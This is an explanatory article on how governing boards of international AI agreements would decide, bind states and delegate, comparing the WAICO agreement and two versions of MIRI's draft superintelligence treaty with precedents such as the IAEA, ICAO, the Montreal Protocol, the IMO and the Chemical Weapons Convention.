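# The powers of a governing board in an international AI agreement: decisions, review and delegation

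## What is the governing board of an international agreement?

A governing board is a smaller group of member states that runs an international organisation between meetings of the full membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has about 180 members and a Board of Governors of 35. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 members and an Executive Council of 41. The names and powers of these boards vary by treaty. Some boards can place legal duties on a state, while others can only ask it to act.

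Several draft treaties on artificial intelligence would create an organisation with such a board to limit or supervise the training of the most capable models. As of December 2026, no organisation like this is operating, so anyone designing a board for AI has to work from the drafts, the few AI agreements that states have signed, and the experience of older agencies in other fields.

### Plenary, board and secretariat

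International regulators usually have three main bodies, or organs, each with its own powers: a plenary, a secretariat and a board. The plenary, often called the conference of the parties or the assembly, includes every party to the treaty. It typically meets once a year or less, elects the board and approves the budget. The secretariat is the permanent staff of lawyers, engineers and inspectors, who are led by a director-general or secretary-general and work for the organisation rather than their home governments. The board's members are states, each of which sends a representative who votes on instructions from home. The board meets several times a year (the IAEA's usually meets five times) to supervise the secretariat and decide matters that cannot wait for the plenary.

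A treaty may add other organs, such as a tribunal or a scientific committee. An existing organ may also create a new one, called a subsidiary organ, to help with its work. A subsidiary organ normally has only the powers that its creator gives it.

One reason to have a board is that a small group can discuss proposals faster than the full membership. If each delegation speaks for five minutes, one round of statements takes almost sixteen hours with 190 delegations and under three hours with 35. A board can also meet at short notice, because its members usually keep representatives in or near the city where the organisation is based. That would matter if inspectors found an unapproved training run that was due to finish in six weeks.

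Secrecy is another reason to have a small board. An inspector's report on an AI developer could describe the location of a data centre, the design of an unreleased model or an unpatched security flaw. Governments will more readily share such material with 35 states than with 190, although a board of 35 could still leak it. A board can also include states for their expertise. The IAEA's statute reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, whose governments understand reactors best and also have the most to regulate.

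How quickly a small board can act also depends on how much its members already agree. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, attributes the speed of clubs such as the G7 and the OECD partly to their members already agreeing on a good deal. A small board that included both the United States and China would lack that shared ground, so it might act more slowly.

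A governing board leaves most member states without a vote on its decisions. In an agreement with 190 parties and a 35-seat board, 155 states have no seat. If the board can bind them, they take on duties they had no vote on. Elections, rotation and regional quotas reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### How a rule change moves through the organs

Suppose an AI treaty forbids anyone to train a model above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform) unless the regulator has approved the safeguards. The treaty allows the board to change the threshold. Engineers in the secretariat find that better training methods now produce the same dangerous abilities with about a third of the computation, so the director-general proposes that the board lower the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

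This board has 30 members. The chair first checks the quorum, the number of members that must be present for a decision to be valid. The quorum is 20 and 26 members are present, so the meeting can go ahead. The chair then tries for consensus. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, defines consensus in the explanatory report to its AI treaty as a decision taken "in the absence of sustained objection and without a formal vote". Consensus requires less than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent. Here seven states object, so the chair calls a vote. Fifteen members vote in favour, seven against and four abstain.

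Whether a proposal passes depends on the wording of the treaty. A simple majority is more than half of the votes counted. A qualified majority is a required share above half, commonly two-thirds, and sometimes comes with further conditions, such as support from each region. The treaty must also specify which members the share is calculated from. Many treaties count only members "present and voting", which leaves out those who abstain, while others count every member of the board, including those who are absent.

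| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 15 for, 7 against, 4 abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of members present and voting | 12 of 22 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of members present and voting | 15 of 22 | Passes |
| Simple majority of all board members | 16 of 30 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all board members | 20 of 30 | Fails |
| Consensus | No sustained objection | Fails |

So a proposal can win by more than two to one and still lack a majority of the whole board, because 15 votes are exactly half of 30 and the rule requires more than half. Under the rules that count all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. *International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the questions that designers of an AI body have yet to settle. The choice of which members to measure a majority against belongs on the same list.

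Suppose the treaty requires two-thirds of members present and voting, so the lower figure is adopted. What states must do next depends on whether the board adopted it as a binding decision or a recommendation. A binding decision would legally oblige all parties to follow it, including the seven that voted no and those without a seat on the board. If it were a recommendation, a state could consider it and keep the old figure without breaking any rule.

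Either way, the board's act would not normally apply directly to companies. Treaties mostly bind states, so each government would have to write the new figure into its own law or licence conditions, and national officials would then apply it to developers. The regulator's inspectors would check that they had done so. A government that thought the board had misread the evidence or exceeded its powers might ask the board to reconsider, go to the plenary, or bring a case before a tribunal if the treaty provided one. The parties could also reconsider the threshold at a review conference, held at set intervals to assess how the treaty is working.

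If the threshold needed to change every few months, the board might prefer not to vote on it each time. It could authorise a technical committee to set the threshold anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. This is delegation, in which one organ authorises another to use some of its powers. The seven outvoted states would have more at stake than in the original vote, because they would be outvoted on the delegation and then have no vote on later changes unless the board took the power back.

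### The organisation's own affairs and the duties of states

Most of a board's decisions are much more routine than setting a compute threshold. It approves spending plans, appoints senior staff, sets agendas and adopts rules of procedure. States accept majority voting on these internal matters fairly readily, because the organisation would get little done if every decision needed every member's consent. But they generally expect the treaty to state clearly any power to tell a government what it must prohibit on its own territory.

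The two are not always easy to separate. A budget is an internal matter, but members have to pay for it. A rule of procedure that sets how many votes each member has can largely determine who wins later disputes. The only treaty conference designed specifically for AI so far is a good example of this, though it has not yet met.

 XX

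## What powers do AI agreements and drafts give to a board?

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has a plenary conference but creates no smaller board. The conference will write its own rules of procedure, so it is not yet known what a proposal will need to pass, and it may not be known for some time. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it.

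Other texts are more specific about who decides and by what vote. The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which countries began signing in July 2026, gives mild powers to a body in which every member sits. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, would give severe powers to a board of fifteen countries in one version and two in the other.

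### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories listed in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any member of the European Union. By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

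The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China ratified first, in November 2026, and the Russian government accepted the agreement by decree later that month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date both the decree and the agreement take effect. The date probably applies only to the decree, because China and Russia account for only two of the three approvals needed. Unless another signatory has ratified without publicity, WAICO does not yet legally exist.

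WAICO has only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council takes the decisions and meets annually. Its quorum is two-thirds of all member states, which makes sense only if every member has a seat, so the Council is a plenary rather than a governing board like the IAEA's.

Most of the Council's powers, as Magliveras describes them, concern the organisation's own affairs. It elects a chairperson, admits new members, adopts the financial regulations and sets each member's annual contribution, using a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. It also decides whether WAICO may accept money from outsiders, including companies and private individuals. The agreement forbids contributions that would distort the organisation's purposes, which could be hard to judge if an AI developer offered to fund a programme on technical standards.

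The Council has no evident power to tell a member what to prohibit. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, training people, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source software. The agreement confines these functions to civilian AI, and none of them resembles licensing, inspection or a limit on training. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, but the functions he lists give that idea little support, since governments can align their standards without giving anyone authority to impose them.

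The Council must first try to decide by consensus. It may vote only when it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", and a proposal then needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The chair is the obvious person to judge when that point has been reached, but the agreement does not detail the chair's authority, so the Council will have to settle this in its rules of procedure. Until it does, a minority could plausibly delay a vote by insisting that talks continue.

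Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision if all 29 original signatories joined. If only the quorum of 20 attended and everyone voted, a decision would need 14 votes, because 13 is just under the required two-thirds. He also worries that in a WAICO with only three members, two would make a quorum and one vote could be enough. That could happen only if the other state abstained, because a vote against would leave the proposal with half of the votes and it would fail. States that ratify early still have an advantage, because they can adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before the others join.

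The Council may also establish subsidiary bodies "as necessary". Magliveras mentions no special majority for this, so the ordinary rule of consensus if possible and otherwise two-thirds presumably applies. If all 38 members voted, 26 could create an executive committee of ten over the objections of the other 12. WAICO would then have a body much closer to a governing board, although its founding agreement never mentions one. It is less clear how much authority the Council could delegate to such a committee. A member that objected could withdraw with at least a year's notice, but it would still owe any unpaid contributions.

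### A fifteen-member council that votes by majority

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives its board far more to decide because it restricts AI development. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would also have to move any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites open to inspection. Changing any of these thresholds could make a company's main business illegal, or legal again.

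The other version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its Article III follows the traditional three-organ pattern and would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms, five each year, with seats spread across the world's regions.

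The permanent members of the Council would keep their seats but have no veto. Each member would have one vote, and nearly every decision would pass by majority, including approval of a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a site that another state suspects of breaking the rules. The Council could therefore order an inspection in the United States or China even if both voted no. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would take a two-thirds vote. The quorum would be two-thirds of the Council, or ten members.

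The drafting is unclear about what counts as a majority. One list requires "a majority" without specifying of whom. Under a separate paragraph, the Council must seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. If ten members voted, six would be enough under that paragraph, but a majority of the whole Council would be eight. If the paragraph governs only the Secretariat's proposed rule changes, as its position in the article suggests, then inspections could need eight votes where a new compute threshold needs six, a difference that seems unintended.

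The 24-hour limit would prevent a state that wanted to keep talking from delaying a vote by more than a day, a problem that WAICO leaves to its chair. A day is very little time for a diplomat to get instructions from home on a technical matter, though, so members would probably start consulting well before the 24 hours began.

The Conference would meet at least once a year to set overall policy, adopt the budget and consider cases of non-compliance that the Council reported. It would also adopt and revise the treaty's annexes, where most of the technical detail would go, but only on the Council's recommendation. Eight states on the Council could therefore keep an amendment to an annex off the Conference's agenda even if most of the parties wanted it. But the Conference would elect ten of the Council's fifteen members and could replace five of them within a year. Article III gives each party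 one vote in the Conference and sets a quorum, but does not state what majority the Conference needs.

Article III does not give the Council a general power to delegate. The Secretariat gets its authority directly from the treaty. The Director-General can create and disband technical divisions, propose changes to definitions and inspection methods, and make certain urgent changes alone.

### A two-member council with vetoes

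Scher and colleagues keep much of this structure but remove the Conference. Their Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It decides overall policy and the budget, which the other version leaves to the full membership. It also approves challenge inspections, appoints the Director-General and oversees a Coalition Technical Body, which does the work of the Secretariat. All "proactive" decisions of the Council require consensus, and without it nothing changes. A single member can also veto any decision of the technical body.

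Their main reason for this design is that no agreement on AI would work without both the United States and China, so the countries that already hold power over AI should make the decisions. They also argue that an agreement can respond faster if fewer states have to consent to a change. And they expect militarily and economically strong states to join only if the terms suit their security interests. The two-member design requires them to give up relatively little, because the United States and China would continue to watch each other with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would do only what has to be done centrally.

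Speed is the weakest of these arguments for the two-member council, because two rivals that each hold a veto may never reach a decision. In the fifteen-member version, a vote would end a disagreement between the United States and China after a day, while in the smaller council it could last indefinitely. A better argument for the smaller council is that a rule either power rejected might not survive long, even if a majority had approved it.

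The effect of deadlock depends on the rules already in force. The draft begins with a ban, so if the two members can't agree, the ban stays. Neither could loosen it alone, which is presumably what people worried about superintelligence would want, but neither could tighten it alone either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft's ban on much AI research is supposed to slow this down. If it doesn't, a council that did nothing would allow more capable models every year.

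The consensus rule creates a more immediate problem for inspections. If approving a challenge inspection is a proactive decision, as it appears to be, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Article III does not take away a member's vote when that member is under suspicion. Scher and colleagues rely on other checks, including satellites, whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and inspectors with continuing access to declared chips. These might well catch a secret project, but they would not give the other party a right to enter an undeclared building.

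States outside the Council would have much less power. The Council could invite some of them to "deliberative sessions", where they could debate and see sensitive information but not vote. Only Council members would contribute to the regular budget, but other states would otherwise have all the same duties. If a French company wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. An American company would also need the Chinese inspector's written approval. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, would not be a party. Scher and colleagues hope that it would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has done with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

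The drafters expect that other states with power over AI development might join the Council, but they leave the choice to negotiation. Article III has no procedure for admitting a member, so the consensus rule would presumably apply and either founder could block a new one. Each new member would also have a veto. If the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council joined, any one of five governments could block a decision, and the Council would lose most of the flexibility that Scher and colleagues wanted from a small body.

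They compare their Council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the two bodies seem to share little beyond overseeing a technical staff. Their other precedents, American-Soviet and later American-Russian arms treaties such as START, fit better. Under those treaties, the two parties themselves were mainly responsible for verification. The two-member Council is much closer to that tradition, although it has a technical agency attached and the rest of the world is invited to join.

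### What the technical body decides

In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Council would rarely deal with an individual AI model, because the treaty itself gives that work to the technical body. The technical body would review the code and data of every planned run above 10²² FLOP and could reject a run if its staff didn't get enough access. It would keep a list of permitted training methods and could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities partway through training. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology, even from the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. It would approve every transfer of AI chips and could require a government to move its chips to fewer sites.

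Either Council member can veto any of these decisions, and here too the draft makes no exception for a state's own case. Suppose the technical body paused a training run in California because the model had begun to help with AI research in ways the inspectors didn't expect. The United States could veto the pause. China's inspector could have refused permission before the run started, but Article IV doesn't clearly let that inspector withdraw consent once training is under way. A drafter could close this gap by adding a sentence that lets a pause order stand unless both members veto it.

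The Council may also delegate "specific authorities" to the technical body. The word "specific" suggests that it could not delegate all its authority at once. Both members would have to agree to a delegation. If revoking one also counts as a proactive decision, both would have to agree to that too, so a member that changed its mind could not end the delegation alone. It could still veto each decision that the technical body made under the delegation, which would have nearly the same effect as revocation if the member were willing to use its veto repeatedly and in public.

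It is less clear how the technical body would change the compute thresholds in ordinary times. Article IV allows it to "modify" them under the process in Article III, in which the Director-General proposes changes and the Council can veto recommendations. This could mean that a proposal takes effect unless a member objects, or that it has no effect until the Council approves it. The two readings differ when a government doesn't reply, which is common enough in diplomacy to justify a clearer rule.

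### The thirty-day clause

In both versions, if "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that must be in declared sites, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lasts for thirty days and then needs the Council's approval to continue.

Suppose that on 1 June the Director-General learns of a new training method and lowers the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The Council doesn't approve the change, so it lapses at the end of 30 June. Could the Director-General make the same change again on 1 July?

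Nothing in Article III of either version forbids the Director-General from making the same change again after thirty days. The danger that justified the first change may still exist on day 31, and the clause doesn't limit how often the power can be used. The Director-General could also pick a slightly different number, say 2.9 × 10²³, and call it a new change. The counterargument is that the clause requires the Council's approval for anything longer than thirty days, and this requirement would be pointless if the Director-General could renew the change every month. That seems the better reading, especially where the Council has voted on the change and rejected it. But the wording is open enough that a Director-General could try, and a state that disliked the new limit would have to decide whether to obey it before the dispute was resolved.

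The Council's ability to stop a Director-General who tried this differs between the versions. In the two-member version, either government can probably use its veto. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the technical body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". A reissued change would therefore last only as long as both governments tolerated it. The notes suggest that a veto would work even before the thirty days were up, but there is some doubt because the clause also provides that changes "remain in effect" for that period.

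The gap is more serious in the fifteen-member version because no single member has a veto. A majority can refuse to extend a change, but removing the Director-General takes two-thirds, or ten votes if all fifteen members vote. On the permissive reading, a Director-General with six supporters could therefore keep a lower limit in force even if the other nine members rejected it month after month.

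The clause covers "changes", which could loosen limits as well as tighten them. A Director-General could in principle raise the threshold on the ground that some government urgently needed a more capable model to defend against cyberattacks. A month would be long enough to do something irreversible, because a model allowed by the higher threshold would still exist after the change expired.

Thirty days also suits some of these limits better than others. A developer can comply with a lower compute threshold by stopping a run, and Article IV of the paper already requires governments to halt any run they find above the limit. Moving hardware takes longer, and governments have 120 days after the agreement first comes into force to find their chip clusters and bring them to declared sites. At that pace, if the Director-General halved the permitted size of an undeclared cluster, the change would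 expire before most governments could finish complying.

The drafters could fix most of this without losing the ability to act quickly. They could limit the emergency power to changes that tighten the rules, require the Council to vote within the thirty days, and bar the Director-General from reissuing substantially the same change without the Council's consent. Hardware changes might need a longer period, perhaps with an earlier vote in exchange.

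The table sets out the powers of the three councils side by side.

| | WAICO Council | MIRI's fifteen-member Executive Council | MIRI's two-member Executive Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | Apparently every member state | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| What it decides | Membership, finances, contributions, subsidiary bodies | Challenge inspections, the Director-General, technical rule changes | The same, plus overall policy and the budget |
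| How it votes | Consensus, then two-thirds of members present and voting | Majority; two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General | Consensus; each member can also veto the technical body's decisions |
| What it leaves to a plenary | Nothing, because it is the plenary | Overall policy, budget, elections, annexes, reported non-compliance | Nothing, because there is no plenary |
| What it may pass down | May create subsidiary bodies; their powers are not specified | No general delegation clause in Article III | "Specific authorities", subject to each member's veto |
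| Emergency changes by the Director-General | None evident | Thirty days, then a majority of the Council | Thirty days, then approval by both members |

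## When does a board's decision bind states?

A board can bind a state only if the state agreed in advance to let it. In Article 25 of the UN Charter, for example, members agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council. Nine of the council's fifteen members can therefore bind all 193 UN members if no permanent member uses its veto. Without such a clause in its treaty, a board can usually only recommend that governments change their laws, however large its majority.

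The clause must also cover the subject of the decision. A government that accepts a board's authority over compute thresholds has not accepted its authority over all AI matters, and states often disagree about where that authority ends.

### How far a board's powers reach

Unlike states, which can act on almost any subject, an international organisation has only the powers that its members gave it for a particular purpose. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, calls this the principle of speciality. The founding treaty normally lists the organisation's powers, but the Court also recognises some implied ones.

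In the leading case on implied powers, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice concluded that the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for the death of someone working for it, although the Charter does not mention such claims. The General Assembly had asked the question after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The Court reasoned that the UN had to send people to dangerous places and could not work effectively if every claim on their behalf needed joint action by 58 foreign ministries. The UN therefore had the powers that came "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

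Judge Green Hackworth disagreed with part of this. He thought an implied power had to be necessary for using a power that the treaty expressly granted, and that helping the organisation pursue its general aims was not enough.

These two tests could give different results for an AI regulator. Suppose a treaty bans training above a compute threshold and lets the regulator inspect data centres, but has no rule about models trained illegally. The board orders a government to have such a model deleted. On the majority's test, the board could argue that the ban achieves little if the banned model stays in use. On Hackworth's test, a power to inspect does not include a power to destroy, so the order would fail. A drafter who wants the board to have this power should write it into the treaty.

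A large majority does not widen a board's powers. In 1993 the World Health Organization's assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach international law, given the effects on health. The Court refused to answer. It reasoned that the WHO could deal with the health effects, but that these would be the same whether or not the use was lawful, so the question of legality lay outside the organisation's work. One argument for hearing the case was that the assembly had passed the request by the required majority. The Court replied that following the voting rules does not make an act valid if it is beyond the organisation's powers.

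By the same reasoning, a board created to limit the training of AI models could not bind states to a rule on copyright, even if all its members voted for it. Agreement among all the parties to the treaty might have a different effect, because the Court considers later practice that establishes such agreement when it interprets a treaty.

A UN member can ignore a General Assembly recommendation and still owe its share of the cost of carrying it out. Several members refused to pay for the troops the UN sent to the Middle East in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, arguing in part that the Assembly could only make recommendations about peace and security and so could not oblige anyone to fund them. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). It said that some of the Assembly's acts are recommendations, but that others, including its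 decisions on the budget, have "dispositive force and effect".

The UN has no procedure for reviewing whether one of its organs exceeded its powers, so the International Court of Justice concluded that each organ must judge its own powers, at least at first. The Court also presumes that an act is within the UN's powers if it seems suited to one of the UN's purposes. If courts applied the same presumption to an AI regulator, a state that challenged the board's decision would start at a disadvantage. The treaty could reduce that disadvantage by letting a tribunal make the final decision, but the treaty would then have to specify whether the state must comply while the case is pending.

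Even a clear legal answer may not change what governments do. France and the Soviet Union kept refusing to pay after the 1962 opinion. In 1964 the General Assembly avoided formal votes for nearly a whole session so that it would not have to decide whether members in arrears had lost their right to vote.

### Changing a technical rule without a new treaty

The traditional way to change a treaty is a formal amendment, which each government must ratify, often with its parliament's approval. In July 2005 the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material adopted an amendment that needed ratification by two-thirds of them, and it did not take effect until May 2016. During a delay that long, a compute threshold could become obsolete several times.

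Older agencies have quicker ways to change technical rules. Governments accept the procedure once, when they ratify the treaty, and later changes need no ratification. The procedures differ in who votes, how soon a change takes effect and whether a state can opt out of it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gives a governing board the largest role. Its Council, a group of states elected by the full membership, adopts standards for aircraft, pilots and airports by a two-thirds vote. According to ICAO, states then have three months to register disapproval. Unless a majority of all members disapproves, the standard becomes effective about four months after the vote and applies about four months after that. This is a form of tacit acceptance, in which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first. Opponents would need 97 of ICAO's 193 members, so a standard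 that the Council adopts is very unlikely to fail.

Any state can opt out on its own, however. A government that finds a standard impracticable notifies ICAO of a "difference" at least a month before the standard applies, and keeps its own rule. But other countries can refuse to recognise its aircraft and pilot certificates if the requirements behind them fall below ICAO's minimum. An AI treaty could similarly let members refuse chips or models from a country that had opted out. Refusing a dangerous model would give less protection than turning away an unsafe plane, though, because the model could cause harm abroad without anyone importing it.

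The eight months after the vote are only part of the process. A proposal for a new ICAO standard or recommended practice typically takes about two years, including work by technical panels and consultation with governments. A board that wanted to change a compute threshold in a few weeks would need to shorten the technical work and consultation as well as the legal steps.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, lets its plenary decide but allows no opt-out. Once the treaty covers a chemical, the parties can tighten the limits on it by an "adjustment", drawing on expert assessment panels. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, Article 2 requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the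 UN circulates it. It binds every party, including those that voted no, so a state that cannot accept it has to leave the Protocol.

In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005. To add a new chemical, they must adopt a formal amendment, as they did for hydrofluorocarbons in Kigali in 2016, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let the parties lower a compute threshold quickly but require ratification for any new kind of limit, such as a cap on the number of chips in a country.

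The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance for much of its technical law. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt amendments to the annexes of MARPOL, its main pollution treaty. States then have at least ten months to object. An amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors together have half the tonnage of the world's merchant fleet. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends, at least sixteen months after adoption. A party can still opt out by declaring, before the amendment takes effect, that it does not accept it or must first approve it expressly.

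The tonnage test protects states with large fleets, whose ships would bear most of the cost of a new rule. The United States probably has more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so a test based on that capacity instead of tonnage would let it block any amendment alone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for making administrative and technical changes to parts of its annexes quickly if no party objects. These parts include the schedules, which list the chemicals under special control. The Director-General evaluates a proposal within 60 days, and the Executive Council then has 90 days to recommend that the parties accept or reject it. If the Council recommends acceptance and no party objects within another 90 days, the change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the plenary, which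 can approve it by two-thirds of the members present and voting if consensus fails. Parties cannot opt out of a change approved by either route.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, a nerve agent from a family developed in the Soviet Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list these chemicals. Later that year the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of them, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made its own proposal. The dispute reached the plenary, which adopted versions of both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The parties still had to negotiate the change, but the simplified procedure allowed it to take effect without ratification in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

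Of these four organisations, only ICAO's board adopts the change itself, and any state can opt out. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention allow no opt-out, but every party has a vote in the plenary or can send the matter there. Most governments seem to want either a vote on a new rule or a way to opt out of it. MIRI's draft appears to give most parties neither when its fifteen-member council changes a compute threshold. The Security Council is the obvious precedent for giving a small body that much power, but its five permanent members insisted on vetoes.

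### The stalled vote on shipping emissions

A simplified procedure still depends on enough states voting for the change. In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee, which is open to every member state, approved a draft "net-zero framework" by 63 votes to 16. The framework would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel, tighten that limit over time, and charge ships that exceed it. It would apply to ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tons, which produce more than 85% of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

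The committee met again in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States had threatened the framework's supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed 57 to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, so the committee did not adopt the framework.

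Delaying the framework was much easier than adopting it. The adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adoption would have needed two-thirds, or 71 votes if the same 106 states had taken part. Some of those states might have been ineligible, because only parties to the relevant annex may vote on amending it. If everyone who opposed the delay had voted for the framework, it would have had 49 votes. A stricter rule on adjournments would probably not have helped, since a majority that wants to delay a proposal is also large enough to deny it two-thirds. The delay may have saved the framework from defeat. Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, reported that neither side could find a winning majority as the session went on.

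Atchison also describes a push to change the mechanism if the framework won the vote, apparently referring to tacit acceptance, which MARPOL lets the parties replace with explicit acceptance when they adopt an amendment. The framework would then have needed approval from two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's tonnage between them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) names Liberia and Panama, which have two of the world's largest ship registers, among the strong opponents, so approval could have taken years.

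The IMO (2025) announced that members would use the extra year to work towards consensus. In March 2026 the United States instead asked them to drop the Net-Zero Framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The framework survived the spring session with support from between 55 and 59 states, though the committee kept alternatives open. By September, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, some observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money, but delegates still had no agreed text.

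Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations argued during the November talks that mandatory payments fall outside the relevant annex of MARPOL. Their objection resembles the point in the WHO case. If they are right, no majority can create the charge by amending that annex. Even if they are wrong, a government that lost the vote could still cite the argument as a respectable reason to refuse to comply.

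The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the adjourned session to resume and vote, but it used the day for the ordinary committee meeting instead, and there was no vote on adoption. Members had submitted four proposals to amend the annex, but the committee did not consider any of them for adoption, according to a Greek account of a ship classification society's analysis, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Lloyd’s Register* (2026). The committee approved an outline for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the framework, partly because companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping and earn a return instead of paying into a fund.

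MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October, and that carbon pricing can now start in 2029 at the earliest. If the committee adopted a text in October 2027, the sixteen-month wait would end in February 2029.

Tacit acceptance could not help a proposal win its vote, because it begins only after the vote. It may have made the vote harder to win, since a government has less reason to oppose a rule it can later decline to ratify than one that will bind it unless it objects. The right to opt out of a MARPOL amendment probably did little to reassure opponents, because other countries could apply the rules to any ship that entered their ports. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if its members could formally opt out of a new limit but still lose access to chips or customers.

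### One threshold by six routes

In this example, an AI treaty with 100 parties bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. New methods have made smaller runs dangerous, so on 1 January 2028 the responsible organ votes to cut the threshold to 10²³ FLOP. One party opposes the cut, and a developer on its territory plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP for 1 October 2028. The table shows whether the treaty would permit the run under each procedure if every notice goes out on the day of the vote or approval. It omits the IMO's tonnage test.

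| Route | Vote needed for the cut | When it takes effect | Whom it binds | The run on 1 October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Plenary vote, then ratification by 67 parties | On the 67th ratification, perhaps years later | Parties that ratify | Permitted |
| ICAO standard | Two-thirds of the board | About 1 September 2028, unless 51 parties disapprove | All parties except those that notify a difference | Permitted if the state gave notice by about 1 August |
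| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Two-thirds of parties voting, with a majority in each group of countries | 1 July 2028 | All parties | Forbidden |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of parties voting | 1 May 2029, unless 34 parties object | All parties except those that declare otherwise | Permitted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention change | Board recommendation and no objection from any party | About 28 September 2028 | All parties | Forbidden, unless a party objected |
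| Recommendation | Simple majority of the board | No binding effect | No party | Permitted |

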